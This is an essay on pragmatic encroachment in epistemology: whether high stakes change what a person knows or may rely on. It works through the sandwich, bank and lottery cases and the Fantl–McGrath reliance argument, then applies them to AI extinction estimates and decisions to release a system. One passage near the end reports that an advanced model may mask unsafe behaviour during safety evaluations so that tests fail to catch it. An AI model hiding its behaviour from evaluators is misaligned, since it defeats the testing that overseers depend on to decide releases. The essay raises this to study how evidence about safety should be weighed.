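# Pragmatic encroachment and whether catastrophic stakes should change beliefs about AI

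## Where could stakes enter what we think about AI catastrophe?

Pragmatic encroachment is the view in epistemology that what is at stake for a person can affect whether they know something, or are justified in believing it, even when their evidence stays the same. Purists hold the opposing view, that knowledge and justification depend only on evidence and other matters that bear on truth. Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, describes purism as the orthodoxy, though one that many epistemologists had recently given up. The standard examples in this debate are small and domestic, but some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence say that it could kill everyone. If stakes ever matter to belief, one would expect them to matter there.

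Lloyd (2026), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, gives a simple version of one of the examples. In the morning a host makes two sandwiches that look nearly identical, one with peanut butter and one with a nut-free spread, and puts them in the fridge with the peanut butter one on the left. At lunchtime the host remembers the order. Ordinarily, people would say the host knows that the sandwich on the right is nut-free. Then a guest mentions a severe peanut allergy. The host's memory is as good as it was a minute ago and nobody has touched the fridge, but some philosophers say that the host no longer knows the sandwich on the right is nut-free.

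*Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder, 2011) describes an earlier version of the case. The host has a peanut butter sandwich and an almond butter sandwich that look alike, and only the peanut butter would harm the allergic guest. The host also has a tuna sandwich, which is easy to recognise by sight. The guest would only slightly prefer the almond butter to it. If Lloyd's fridge also held a tuna sandwich, the host there would have a safe option almost as good as the almond butter. Whether anyone deciding about AI has such an option is disputed, so conclusions drawn from the sandwich cases may not apply to AI.

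### The terms

Evidence for or against a claim is whatever makes the claim more or less likely to be true. Kim's example is rain: clouds are evidence about whether it will rain today if the probability of rain given clouds differs from the probability of rain without that information. By this test the allergy is no evidence about the sandwiches. The probability that the right-hand one is nut-free, given that the guest has an allergy, is the same as it was before. A person has justification for a belief when the evidence supports it strongly enough, and to know a claim the person must at least believe it, with justification, and be right. (Most philosophers think knowledge takes something more than that, but the extra ingredient makes no difference here.)

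Jackson's *Belief and Credence* separates two attitudes that the word "belief" can refer to. Outright belief is taking a claim to be true. It has no degrees, so a person either believes the claim, disbelieves it, or withholds judgement. Credence is a degree of confidence, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that it is raining still leaves open that it is dry, in a way that someone who simply believes it is raining does not. Philosophers disagree about how the two attitudes are related. Some think outright belief is just credence above a threshold, some think a credence is a belief about a probability, and others think people have both attitudes and that neither reduces to the other.

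### Four places where the allergy might matter

The host might start with a credence of 0.98 that the sandwich on the right is nut-free, then lower the credence itself to, say, 0.9 on hearing about the allergy. Ross and Schroeder report that most philosophers would object because they think confidence should follow only the evidence. Ross and Schroeder cite Jason Stanley as a dissenter. The minority view that stakes and urgency change credences themselves is called credal pragmatism here.

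Alternatively, the host's credence stays at 0.98 and the credence needed for belief or knowledge goes up. Perhaps 0.98 is enough for knowledge when a mistake would mildly disappoint a guest, but not when it would kill one. This is pragmatic encroachment in the strict sense, and its best-known defence starts from a supposed link between knowing a claim and being entitled to act on it. Kim notes that the stakes might affect whether the host believes the claim at all, or how strong the host's evidence has to be. Contextualists instead hold that the word "know" changes its meaning with the conversation, and that its meaning is more demanding in a conversation about allergies.

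Stakes might also bear on what the host may say. A host who says "The one on the right is nut-free" invites the guest to eat it, while one who says "I think it's the one on the right, but I wouldn't risk it" does not. Kim retells a case from the philosopher Keith DeRose in which three office workers see an often-absent colleague's hat on his door and overhear a remark suggesting that he is in. One collects on a small bet by saying she knows he was at work. Another has the same evidence, but when the police ask whether she could testify that he was at work, she says only that it seems quite likely. DeRose uses the two conversations to argue about the meaning of "know". Some of his opponents reply that we are reacting to what it would be proper to assert, and that who knows what is the same in both.

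That leaves action, where hardly anyone disagrees. The host should serve the tuna, because a slightly less pleasant lunch is better than a 2% chance of killing the guest. The host should therefore not rely on the claim about the right-hand sandwich, where relying on a claim means treating it as settled when deciding what to do, without hedging against its being false. Evidentialists, who think that justified belief depends on evidence alone, can accept this. In Lloyd's account, they answer that the host still knows which sandwich is nut-free, because the evidence is the same, and that the allergy changes only how the host should act. This reply has some force, because both sides expect the host to choose the tuna, so the choice alone cannot show that the host has lost any knowledge.

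### What counts as a stake

In this debate, stakes are what a person, or anyone else affected, would gain or lose depending on whether a claim is true. When the losses would fall on other people, as with the allergic guest, philosophers also speak of moral encroachment. Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, finds it remarkable how little analysis the notion of stakes has received, and distinguishes stakes that attach to events, to knowledge and to actions.

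The distinction that matters most here is the one *Stakes and Beliefs* (Armendt, 2009) draws between stakes tied to the truth of a belief and stakes tied to its presence. Pascal's wager is the familiar example of stakes tied to a belief's presence. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that believing in God is in our interest because, if God exists, believers stand to gain an infinite reward for believing. In the kitchen example, the stakes depend on whether the sandwich the guest eats contains peanut butter, and nobody gains or loses anything merely because the host has an opinion about the fridge.

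Arguments about AI often involve benefits and costs of the Pascal kind. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, relays a *Financial Times* report that some staff at leading AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off, out of fear that their work could cause serious harm. They would presumably feel better if they believed otherwise. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complains that every warning of extinction brings the companies billions more in venture capital. If that is right, it is a good reason to check for bias. But the distress and the investment result from people holding or voicing a belief, and would do so even if the belief were false. Pragmatic encroachment does not justify believing what is comforting or lucrative,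 as Lloyd notes of wishful thinking. The relevant stakes are the deaths or lost freedom that would follow if AI turned out to be catastrophic.

### Two claims about AI

People who talk about "AI risk" often mean one of two claims without saying which. The first is that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanent loss of control, meaning that humans could never again direct or stop the systems that run their world. This is a forecast about machines that mostly do not exist yet, and it needs a date before anyone can assign it a sensible probability. The second is that a particular system can be released without catastrophe, which concerns one product and one decision, usually within weeks.

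A person can consistently worry about the forecast while feeling fairly relaxed about a particular release. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relays BBC reporting, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but was worried about what might come once the technology began to improve itself.

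The release claim is the one that resembles the claim about the sandwich. Both are reassuring, someone is about to rely on them, and the harm from being wrong would be enormous. Even if high stakes take away the host's justification for believing that the right-hand sandwich is nut-free, they do not justify believing that it is the peanut butter one, and the host still gives that a credence of 0.02. Likewise, if high stakes lead someone to stop believing outright that a system is safe, that person is withholding judgement. They have not come to believe that the system will kill anyone, still less that the general forecast is true.

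The four places also differ in their practical consequences. Suppose an engineer has a credence of 0.999 that a new system can be released without catastrophe. If stakes bear on credence, she should be less sure than that. If they bear on knowledge, she can keep her 0.999 but should not regard the matter as known. If they bear on assertion, she can keep her private opinion, but her public report should give the evidence and the remaining doubt instead of saying flatly that the system is safe. If they bear only on action, she may know that the system is safe, say so, and still hold it back for another month of testing.

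### How far apart the estimates are

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed in a post that Marcus reproduces, and wrote of that outcome, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for the work behind today's AI, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

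Others are far outside this range. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told Forlini he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Marcus dismisses extinction by 2030 but thinks AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks.

Part of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years, whereas Amodei's is for an unspecified bad outcome with no date. Surveys with fixed wording help a little. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the probabilities that AI experts and practised forecasters gave, in May and June 2026, for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. If AI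 progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert gave 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures were 5% and 10%. These figures include catastrophes that kill everyone within five years, so the same experts' figures for sudden extinction can be no higher and are probably a good deal lower. Hubinger's figure for a single decade is therefore well above what the median expert expects, even in the rapid case and even by 2100. The survey does not count a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive.

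For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in mid-2024 and got 4,260 usable responses (under 8% of those invited replied). Among other things, they asked what one thing about AI worried each researcher most, and only 3% named an existential risk. Someone could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fake news next year, so this result doesn't show that researchers think extinction very unlikely, though it is sometimes taken as evidence that they do. O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for probabilities, because it hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Hinton might partly agree, since he told CNN, in remarks quoted by Axios, that people who put numbers on this are "really just making a wild guess". A stated 10% may therefore be much less well grounded than the host's 98%, which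 rests on a memory from that morning.

### Why agreement on the number does not settle the policy

Suppose a government proposes a one-year pause in training the most capable systems. Ines and Paul both think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent loss of control without a pause. Ines thinks a pause would lower the chance to 8% by giving safety researchers more time. Paul thinks it would stay at 10% because less careful developers abroad would use the year to catch up. Ruth thinks the chance is only 1% without a pause, and that a pause would halve it.

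Suppose all three count the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units and the pause, with its delayed medicines and lost income, as a loss of 4. (The units are invented, and many people would put the catastrophe far higher.) The expected benefit of the pause is the drop in probability multiplied by the size of the loss. That is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 for Ines, 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 for Ruth, and zero for Paul. Ines and Ruth therefore support the pause, although their credences differ by a factor of ten, while Paul opposes it, although he has the same credence as Ines. They could also disagree because of their values. If Paul accepted Ines's probabilities but counted the pause as a loss of 30, he would still oppose it.

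Something like this happened at Anthropic. Coxon left, while Hubinger said publicly that Coxon was right about the danger but stayed, and wrote that the company was trying its best. According to Coxon, quoted in TechSpot (2026), people there understand the stakes but carry on because they believe that no one else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first. This is close to Paul's reasoning. Others reason more like Ruth. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology we could not be confident of surviving is enough to call for urgent research and precautionary measures.

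## Why do some philosophers say high stakes can take knowledge away?

Philosophers who defend pragmatic encroachment often begin with a pair of stories about a bank. *The Pragmatic Encroachment Debate* (Roeber 2016) gives a typical version. Hannah is driving home on a Friday afternoon with a pay cheque to deposit. The queue at the bank is long and it hardly matters when she deposits the cheque, so she considers coming back on Saturday morning. When Sarah points out that many banks close on Saturdays, Hannah says she knows this one will be open, because she stops there every Saturday. In the other story, Hannah has the same memories and is just as confident, but she faces an enormous fine if the cheque isn't in by noon on Saturday. Sarah asks whether she knows that the bank hasn't changed its hours, and Hannah says she doesn't know it will be open.

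Many philosophers think Hannah speaks truly both times, as she would if the fine had taken away her knowledge. Experiments can test whether most other people agree. Another argument for encroachment does not depend on how anyone judges the bank case.

### The argument from reliance

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath have defended this argument, in one form or another, since 2002. As Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, present it, it comes down to four steps:

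1. If you know a claim, you can rely on it.
2. You can know a claim without being certain of it.
3. Whether a given degree of support, short of certainty, is good enough for reliance can vary with the stakes.
4. So whether you know a claim can vary with the stakes, even when your support for it stays the same.

"Certain" here means having the best possible support for a claim, whatever one happens to feel about it.

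Fantl and McGrath, in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, support the link between knowing and relying by pointing out that people use the word "know" to defend or criticise actions. A man who drives home the night before Thanksgiving without stopping for yams tells his wife that he knows they have some. A father whose daughter missed work to check on his air conditioner on a 100-degree day tells her that she knew he would turn it on. It is hard to see how such remarks could defend or criticise anything if people could know something and still be wrong to act on it. The daughter's best defence is not just that she didn't feel sure but that she was in no position to know, because her father sometimes forgets and people die in such heat.

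They also have a more formal argument. Suppose the driver knows that there are yams at home, and that if there are, driving straight home is the best thing he can do. He can then infer, and so know, that driving straight home is best. If he knows that, it is surely rational for him to do it. ("Best" means what will actually turn out best, not what looks best on his evidence, so this last step isn't true by definition.) The same reasoning applies to Hannah when she faces the fine. If she still knows that the bank will be open, she can infer, and so know, that going home now is the best thing she can do. A purist then seems forced to say that it would be irrational for her to do what she knows is best.

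One could reply that "I know" merely suggests that the speaker's evidence is good enough to act on, just as telling a stranded motorist "There's a garage round the corner" suggests that the garage sells petrol. But a speaker can withdraw such a suggestion. "There's a garage round the corner, but it's out of petrol" makes sense. By contrast, Fantl and McGrath think it is absurd to say that the daughter knows that going to work is the best thing she can do, but that it would be irrational for her to go. They admit that it is less clearly absurd to say that she knows the air conditioner is on but shouldn't act as if it is. This is why they rely so heavily on knowledge of what is best.

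Fallibilism is the view that knowledge does not require certainty. You can know in the afternoon that your husband will be home around five, even though your justification improves when he walks in. You would then bet on it at worse odds than you would have accepted an hour earlier, so your earlier justification was not the strongest possible. If knowledge required the strongest possible justification, people would know very little of what they ordinarily think they know.

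Suppose you seem to remember parking legally on a quiet rural street where the police have never ticketed anyone. Then you hear that they are about to start. Your memory is as good as it was, but it may now be sensible to check the car rather than rely on that memory. If so, someone with the same evidence but no risk of a ticket could know that their car is legally parked when you don't know that yours is.

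### A threshold for relying on a claim

Fantl and McGrath explain what they mean by relying on a claim in terms of expected utility, which is the value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. They say that if you know a claim, the act with the highest expected utility assuming the claim is true also has the highest expected utility given your actual evidence. A claim that meets this condition is "practically adequate" for you, meaning that the gap between your evidence and certainty makes no difference to what you should do.

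For a choice between two options the condition gives a simple formula. Suppose you can either rely on a claim or play safe. Let *p* be your credence in the claim. Let *g* be what you gain by relying on it, compared with playing safe, if it is true, and let *L* be what you lose, again compared with playing safe, if it is false. Relying then has an expected advantage of *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L*. That is greater than zero when

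*p* > *L* / (*L* + *g*).

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold. Here is what it means for someone whose credence is 0.98:

| Gain if true (*g*) | Loss if false (*L*) | Threshold | Is 0.98 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 1 | 9,999 | 0.9999 | No |
| 1,000 | 9,999 | about 0.91 | Yes |
| 0 | 9 | 1 | No |

If the gain is 1 and the loss is 9, relying on the claim has an expected advantage of 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.8. If the loss is 9,999, the expected advantage is 0.98 − 199.98 = −199. The evidence is the same in both cases. If knowledge requires practical adequacy, a person with a credence of 0.98 might know the claim in the first case but could not know it in the second.

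The threshold of credence above which a person does better to rely on a claim depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, which the phrase "high stakes" tends to hide. With a credence of 0.98, or odds of 49 to 1, relying on the claim is better whenever the loss is less than 49 times the gain. Multiplying both the loss and the gain by a million leaves the threshold unchanged. Raising the gain from 1 to 1,000, with the loss still at 9,999, lowers the threshold to about 0.91. When there is nothing to gain by relying on the claim, even the smallest doubt makes playing safe the better choice, however small the possible loss.

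### Where the defenders disagree

Besides McGrath, the philosophers most closely linked with this argument are Fantl, Jason Stanley and John Hawthorne. Stanley's 2005 book *Knowledge and Practical Interests* relies heavily on pairs of cases like Hannah's. Fantl and McGrath disagree with Stanley about whether the actual stakes matter or the stakes as the person sees them. Suppose the letter about the fine is still unopened in Hannah's kitchen. If actual stakes count, she has already lost her knowledge and has no way of noticing. Fantl and McGrath are not committed to that, and they think that a reasonable but mistaken belief about the stakes can also affect whether someone has knowledge.

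Fantl and McGrath have also changed their formulation. In 2002 they required practical adequacy, but since 2009 they have preferred to say that you know a claim only if it is warranted enough to be among your reasons for action.

Hawthorne and Stanley's *Knowledge and Action* proposes that when your choice depends on whether a claim is true, you may treat the claim as a reason for acting if and only if you know it. They support the "only if" with examples of blame. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe is negligent, on the face of it, and it is no excuse that he felt very confident or that the needle turned out to be fine. People who don't know whether a claim is true can still act on its probability, if they know that. A driver at a fork who knows only that the restaurant is probably on the left may turn left, provided that her reason is the probability and not that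 the restaurant is on the left.

Practical adequacy alone does not capture this. Hawthorne and Stanley imagine someone who sells a lottery ticket with an expected return of two dollars for five dollars, on the grounds that it will lose. Selling is sensible, and would also be sensible on the assumption that the ticket will lose, so the claim that it will lose is practically adequate. But the claim is a bad reason for selling, because the seller doesn't know it. In another of their examples, the owner is offered one cent for a ticket in a draw with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. Here the threshold formula alone gives the right result. An owner who relies on "it will lose" gains a cent if the claim is true and forgoes $4,999.99 if it is false, so the threshold is 0.999998. The owner's credence should be only 0.9999, which is below that threshold.

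Hawthorne and Stanley also think that Fantl and McGrath have the explanation backwards. It sounds natural to say that Hannah shouldn't wait until Saturday because she doesn't know that the bank will be open, but wrong to say that she doesn't know because it would be irrational to wait. This may well be right, but it wouldn't undermine the argument from reliance, which requires only that knowing and being able to rely go together.

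Their third complaint is more technical and more serious. People normally think that if you know two things and conclude that both are true, you know that both are true. Suppose you can do A, which may break two laws, each carrying a ten-pound fine, or B, which carries no risk. You are 0.9 confident that each law is in force and 0.8 confident that both are. Before any fines, A is worth 19 pounds to you and B is worth nothing. The expected fines for A are 18 pounds, so A is better. If you assume that one particular law is in force, the expected fines rise to about 18.89 pounds, and A is still slightly better. If you assume that both are in force, the fines are 20 pounds and B is better. Each claim is therefore practically adequate for you, but their conjunction is not. By that test, you might know that each law is in force without knowing that both are, even after drawing the inference.

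Hawthorne and Stanley avoid this by assigning probability 1 to everything a person knows, since the conjunction of two claims with probability 1 also has probability 1. The person need not feel certain. Someone who knows that he turned the coffee pot off may still feel anxious, and Hawthorne and Stanley doubt that he should go back to check. But on this approach, if high stakes take away Hannah's knowledge that the bank will be open, they can also lower the probability that it will be open, given everything she knows. This ties probabilities to stakes much more closely than most defenders of encroachment want.

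### How belief can change while credence stays the same

Schroeder (2017) points out in *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment* that most defenders of pragmatic encroachment don't think stakes change which credence is justified. They then have to explain how a person can be justified in believing a claim outright on one occasion but not on another, even though a credence of 0.98 is justified on both.

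One explanation is that the credence needed for belief rises with the stakes. Ganson (2008) argues in *Evidentialism and Pragmatic Constraints on Outright Belief* that to believe something outright in a given situation, you must at least be confident enough to be willing to act as if it were true. Brian Weatherson made a similar proposal in 2005, roughly that you believe a claim if taking it for granted would not change your preferences among the relevant options. The host in the sandwich case, with a credence of 0.98, would then believe that the right-hand sandwich is nut-free when the threshold is 0.9 but not when it is 0.9999, even though the host's confidence is the same in both situations. Because knowing something requires believing it, the host would no longer know it either.

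Ross and Schroeder think that this makes belief far too fickle. Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but not confident enough to bet her life on it to win a penny. If the threshold for belief depends on her options, she stops believing it as soon as someone offers her the bet. The theory can also make belief too easy. Hardly anyone will ever face a choice that depends on how the width of Salvador Dalí's moustache compared with the length of Cleopatra's nose, so on a simple version of the theory any credence about the comparison, even zero, would be enough for belief. Weatherson's version avoids this by requiring a credence above 0.5. But an American penny has a 0.5005 chance of landing heads, and Ross and Schroeder point out that a person who knows this would then have to believe that the next penny tossed by a Lithuanian xylophonist will land heads.

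They also object that someone who believes a falsehood is wrong, whereas someone who gave it a credence of 0.99 can fairly say they never ruled out its being false. If belief were just a high enough credence, it seems the believer could say the same.

On Ross and Schroeder's own account, believing a claim involves an automatic disposition to treat it as true when reasoning. In their example, Renzo has twenty minutes to return a rented DVD and is choosing between two trains. He compares the fares and the late fee, and ignores the possibility that a fare has changed or that someone will mug him on the way. If he stopped to weigh every such possibility, the shop would close before he had decided. But the disposition is only a default, and it gives way when the bad consequences of a mistake stand out. Stella can therefore go on believing that steel is stronger than Styrofoam and still turn down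 the bet.

Ross and Schroeder explain how high stakes could take away knowledge even if the belief survives. They distinguish having a belief in the background from actively holding it in the situation at hand, which includes being disposed to reason from it. To know something, they say, you need enough justification to hold it actively. With an allergic guest at the table, it would be irrational for the host to reason from the claim that the right-hand sandwich is nut-free. So on their view the host does not know it, even if the belief remains in the background. A purist will probably answer that knowledge requires only enough justification for the background belief, and it is not obvious how to settle that without already having a view about whether the host knows.

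In *Belief*, Weatherson (2024) has since accepted the objection about being wrong and now treats belief as a willingness to take something as given. For example, two baseball fans, Sully and Mack, can each choose one of two free bets. One pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win this year's World Series, and the other pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully remembers that the Red Sox won in 2004, takes that as given, and chooses the $60 bet because it can't do worse. Mack doesn't take the date as given. He thinks it was very probably 2004, weighs up the chances, and chooses the same bet.

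Interests still matter on the new account. You believe a claim only if you answer the questions you are currently interested in the same way you would if you had been told to assume it. Most people who learned that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415 will readily use that date to work out how many centuries ago it was. A sensible person asked to stake the welfare of all humanity on the date would decline, and Weatherson thinks that, while declining, the person does not believe the battle was in 1415.

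### Knowledge that comes and goes

On this view, knowledge can depend on odd things. Anderson and Hawthorne (2019) raise several awkward cases in *Knowledge, practical adequacy and stakes*. In one, a lot depends on Jones getting to the bank in time, and he doesn't have quite enough evidence that it will be open on Saturday. He then learns that if he queues on Friday he will miss his son's birthday party. Waiting until Saturday is now more attractive, so the threshold of evidence he needs to rely on the bank's being open falls. If it falls far enough, and practical adequacy was all he lacked, then learning the date of the party lets Jones know that the bank will be open on Saturday. In another case, a passenger is unsure whether a train goes to Foxboro and learns that an attendant charges $500 to answer the question. The passenger now has a better reason to board without asking, but surely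 hasn't learned where the train is going.

Anderson and Hawthorne treat the idea that higher stakes make it harder to know as central to encroachment, and they argue that it does not fit with practical adequacy. Fantl and McGrath reply that they never held this view. They claim only that in some pairs of cases, a difference in stakes makes a difference to knowledge. They would accept a looser version, that it gets harder to know insofar as higher stakes tend to make reliance improper. This version is right, because a larger loss raises the threshold if everything else stays the same, but other things often change too.

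They reply to the case of Jones that being right to take a chance on a claim is different from having it as a reason. It would be very strange for him to hear the date of the party and conclude that he may now take it for granted that the bank will be open on Saturday. He may be right to skip the queue, but he can't treat it as settled that the bank will be open. If he can't rely on the claim in that fuller sense, the link between knowledge and reliance doesn't imply that he knows it. I think this reply works, but it has a drawback.

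If passing the threshold is not enough to justify relying on a claim, the formula no longer determines who may rely on what, and "warranted enough to be a reason" is much harder to quantify.

The reply still leaves some odd cases. If an important interview in Foxboro means that you no longer know where the train is going, Fantl and McGrath accept that your knowledge may come back when the interviewer cancels, and that this sounds wrong. They answer that purists have similar trouble. Suppose you know that a politician is honest, then hacked emails appear to show otherwise, and then the emails turn out to be forgeries. A purist should say that you once more know the politician is honest, but going straight back to full confidence feels too quick. The comparison helps only up to a point, because the discovery of the forgery bears on whether the politician is honest, while the cancellation is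 irrelevant to where the train goes.

Hawthorne has an even more extreme example, a bet in which he loses a penny if he was born in England and wins a billion dollars if he wasn't. To rely on having been born there and refuse the bet, he would need the probability that he was to be at least 0.99999999999. Fantl and McGrath point out that nobody has offered him this bet, so their view allows that he knows which country he was born in. They accept that a credible offer would take that knowledge away.

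Schroeder has a case in which the stakes go up and down every few minutes. Sam is riding a Ferris wheel, with a steady credence of 0.98 that her seat belt would hold her if she leaned out. If it failed at the bottom she would fall four feet, and if it failed at the top she would die. Suppose that at the bottom she believes the belt would hold, and at the top she stops believing it. At the top she would pay 2 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the belt would not hold. At the bottom, since she believes it would hold, she would pay 99 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it would. If she buys both, she spends $1.01 on bets that together pay exactly a dollar.

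Sam can avoid the loss if she bets on her credence alone, as she does on the moving-threshold view, because she would then pay no more than 98 cents at the bottom. But her position is still awkward, because at the bottom she believes that the belt would hold and expects that in a minute or two she will rationally give up this belief, which she now considers true.

Schroeder's remedy is to treat a belief as a long-term policy of counting on something, so a single risky afternoon is rarely a good reason to drop one. Hannah can queue on Friday for peace of mind and still believe that the bank will be open. Stakes matter when they last, as they do with a possible penicillin allergy. If you wrongly assume that you have no allergy, you run a serious risk every time you need an antibiotic, and taking an alternative has little downside, so it makes sense to wait for more evidence before believing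 that you have none. The stakes of a claim that some AI system is safe may last in the same way, for as long as people use the system. Schroeder's account makes encroachment much more stable, but it gives up the bank cases that first persuaded many people of encroachment.

### Ways to keep stakes out of knowledge

A purist can accept that people may rely on whatever they know, and still deny that stakes affect knowledge, by holding that only certainty is knowledge. Certainty is enough for reliance whatever the stakes. Fantl and McGrath say they would gladly give up encroachment if someone could defend this view, known as infallibilism, but they don't know of an adequate defence, so they accept encroachment "reluctantly". The problem is the same as in the example of the husband who comes home at five. If infallibilism were true, Hannah would not know that the bank will be open even when nothing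 depends on it, and people would not know most of what they believe about tomorrow.

Contextualists can instead say that Hannah speaks truly both times, because the word "know" sets a higher standard in a conversation about a fine. Schroeder blocks this reading of the bank case by retelling it so that Hannah never says whether she knows anything, and asking what it is rational for her to believe. The link between knowledge and reliance is another problem for contextualists. Suppose a neighbour who has never heard of the fine remarks that Hannah knows the bank is open on Saturdays. This is true by the neighbour's relaxed standard, but Hannah can't rely on it. So "if she knows it, she can rely on it" seems false when the neighbour says it. A contextualist could answer that the neighbour's standard would rise if the neighbour thought about what Hannah ought to do, but this neighbour has no reason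 to think about it.

Other purists deny that people can always rely on what they know. Roeber discusses a case from Baron Reed in which a researcher asks you questions about Roman history. You get a jellybean for each correct answer and an extremely painful electric shock for each wrong one. You are confident that Caesar was born in 100 BC, but it would be foolish to say so for a jellybean. Reed thinks it would be natural to tell the researcher that you know the answer but that giving it isn't worth the risk. Roeber agrees, but thinks it would be just as natural to hesitate and say that you don't know it after all, so the case does not settle anything.

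In Roeber's own counterexample, almost nothing is at stake. A student fills in a 100-question survey in the hope of winning a keychain. Each question gives two statements, and the student must tick exactly one, which has to be true. One question offers "Plato wrote the *Republic*" and "Either 1 = 1 or Plato wrote the *Republic*". The second statement is true whoever wrote the *Republic*, so it is the safe choice, and ticking the first gains nothing even if Plato did write it. The threshold is therefore 1, as it always is when the safe choice gives up nothing. If knowledge requires practical adequacy, the student does not know that Plato wrote the *Republic*, which Roeber finds very hard to believe. This is a good objection to practical adequacy as a general condition on knowledge, but it depends on the riskier answer offering nothing extra to gain. It therefore doesn't show that someone can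 still have knowledge when there is an enormous amount to lose.

In *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, McGrath examines a response that concedes more to the original argument. It grants that whatever Hannah knows is warranted enough to be one of her reasons, but holds that other features of her situation can defeat a reason. So after hearing about the fine, she could still know that the bank will be open, and lose only the use of that knowledge in deciding whether to queue.

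Boyd (2016), in *Pragmatic encroachment and epistemically responsible action*, suspects that the argument conflates two judgements: whether a person knows something, and whether they are acting responsibly on that knowledge. For Boyd, acting responsibly on knowledge means being able to give reason to believe that you have it, and people look for more reasons of this kind in some circumstances than in others. Hannah might know that the bank will be open and still be irresponsible to drive home, if the only reason she can give Sarah is that it usually is. Boyd would then have to say that it can be irresponsible to do what you know is best, which sounds odd, but less odd than calling it irrational. For example, a surgeon may know that she has removed every swab, and the hospital will still expect her to count them.

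## Can anyone know that advanced AI is safe when so much is at stake?

Suppose the engineer from earlier, whose credence is 0.999 that a new system can be released without catastrophe, is deciding whether to release it. Compared with holding it back, releasing it gains 1 unit if it is safe and loses 10,000 if it is not. (The numbers in this section are invented unless they come with a source.) The reliance threshold is 10,000 / 10,001, or about 0.9999, which is above her credence. If she relies on the system being safe and releases it, the expected result is 0.999 − 10, or about −9 units. So if people can rely on whatever they know, she does not know that the system is safe, even though she puts the chance of catastrophe at only 0.1%.

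Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety researchers should take risks of this size seriously. A success rate of 99.9% might count as excellent in most AI research, but when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, the catastrophe may be in the other 0.1%. Navaie concludes that a safety claim should have stronger evidence when the possible failure is worse and harder to reverse. Designers of commercial aircraft, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't propose such a figure for AI, because nobody has the accident records or the well-defined list of possible failures that would give it a clear meaning. The engineer's 0.999 has a similar problem. Her credence is about what one release will do, so it can't simply be a benchmark score, which is a frequency over many trials.

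Her odds that the system is safe are 999 to 1, and she needs 10,000 to 1. She therefore needs new evidence that is just over ten times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. A test that every safe system passes but only one in twenty dangerous systems passes would be enough, because a pass would raise her odds to 19,980 to 1. But Navaie points out that an advanced model may mask unsafe behaviour during an evaluation. If half of all dangerous systems pass for this reason, a pass only doubles her odds. Repeating the test may then add almost nothing, because a system that hid its behaviour once would probably do so again.

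The engineer's position also depends on how much a safe release would gain. If it were worth 20 units, the threshold would fall to about 0.998 and her credence would be high enough. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. Russell (2017), in *How Much is at Stake for the Pragmatic Encroacher*, argues that if the threshold measures how much is at stake, someone guessing which of two boxes contains £1 has exactly as much at stake as someone guessing which contains £1,000. Russell thinks that defenders of encroachment must accept this odd measure, give up standard decision theory, or stop saying that the amount at stake sets the threshold. The measure works well enough as a guide to action, since a system that would cure several diseases is easier to justify releasing than a photo filter with the same risk. But the idea that the cures could help the engineer know that the system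 is safe is much harder to accept. Fantl and McGrath could answer, as they do about the bank, that she may be right to take the chance without being able to treat the system's safety as settled.

Adding a cautious third option can raise the threshold further. Russell extends the formula to several options by comparing the act that would be best if the claim is true with each of the others, then using the highest threshold that results. Suppose the company could start with a trial for a few thousand closely watched users. The trial would gain 0.9 if the system is safe and lose only 500 if it is not, because the company could switch it off early. Compared with the trial, a full release gains 0.1 more if the system is safe and loses 9,500 more if it is not, which raises the threshold to about 0.99999. At the engineer's credence, the trial has an expected value of about 0.4, which is better than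 holding the system back. She can therefore recommend the trial without relying on the claim that the system is safe.

### The same test for a pessimist

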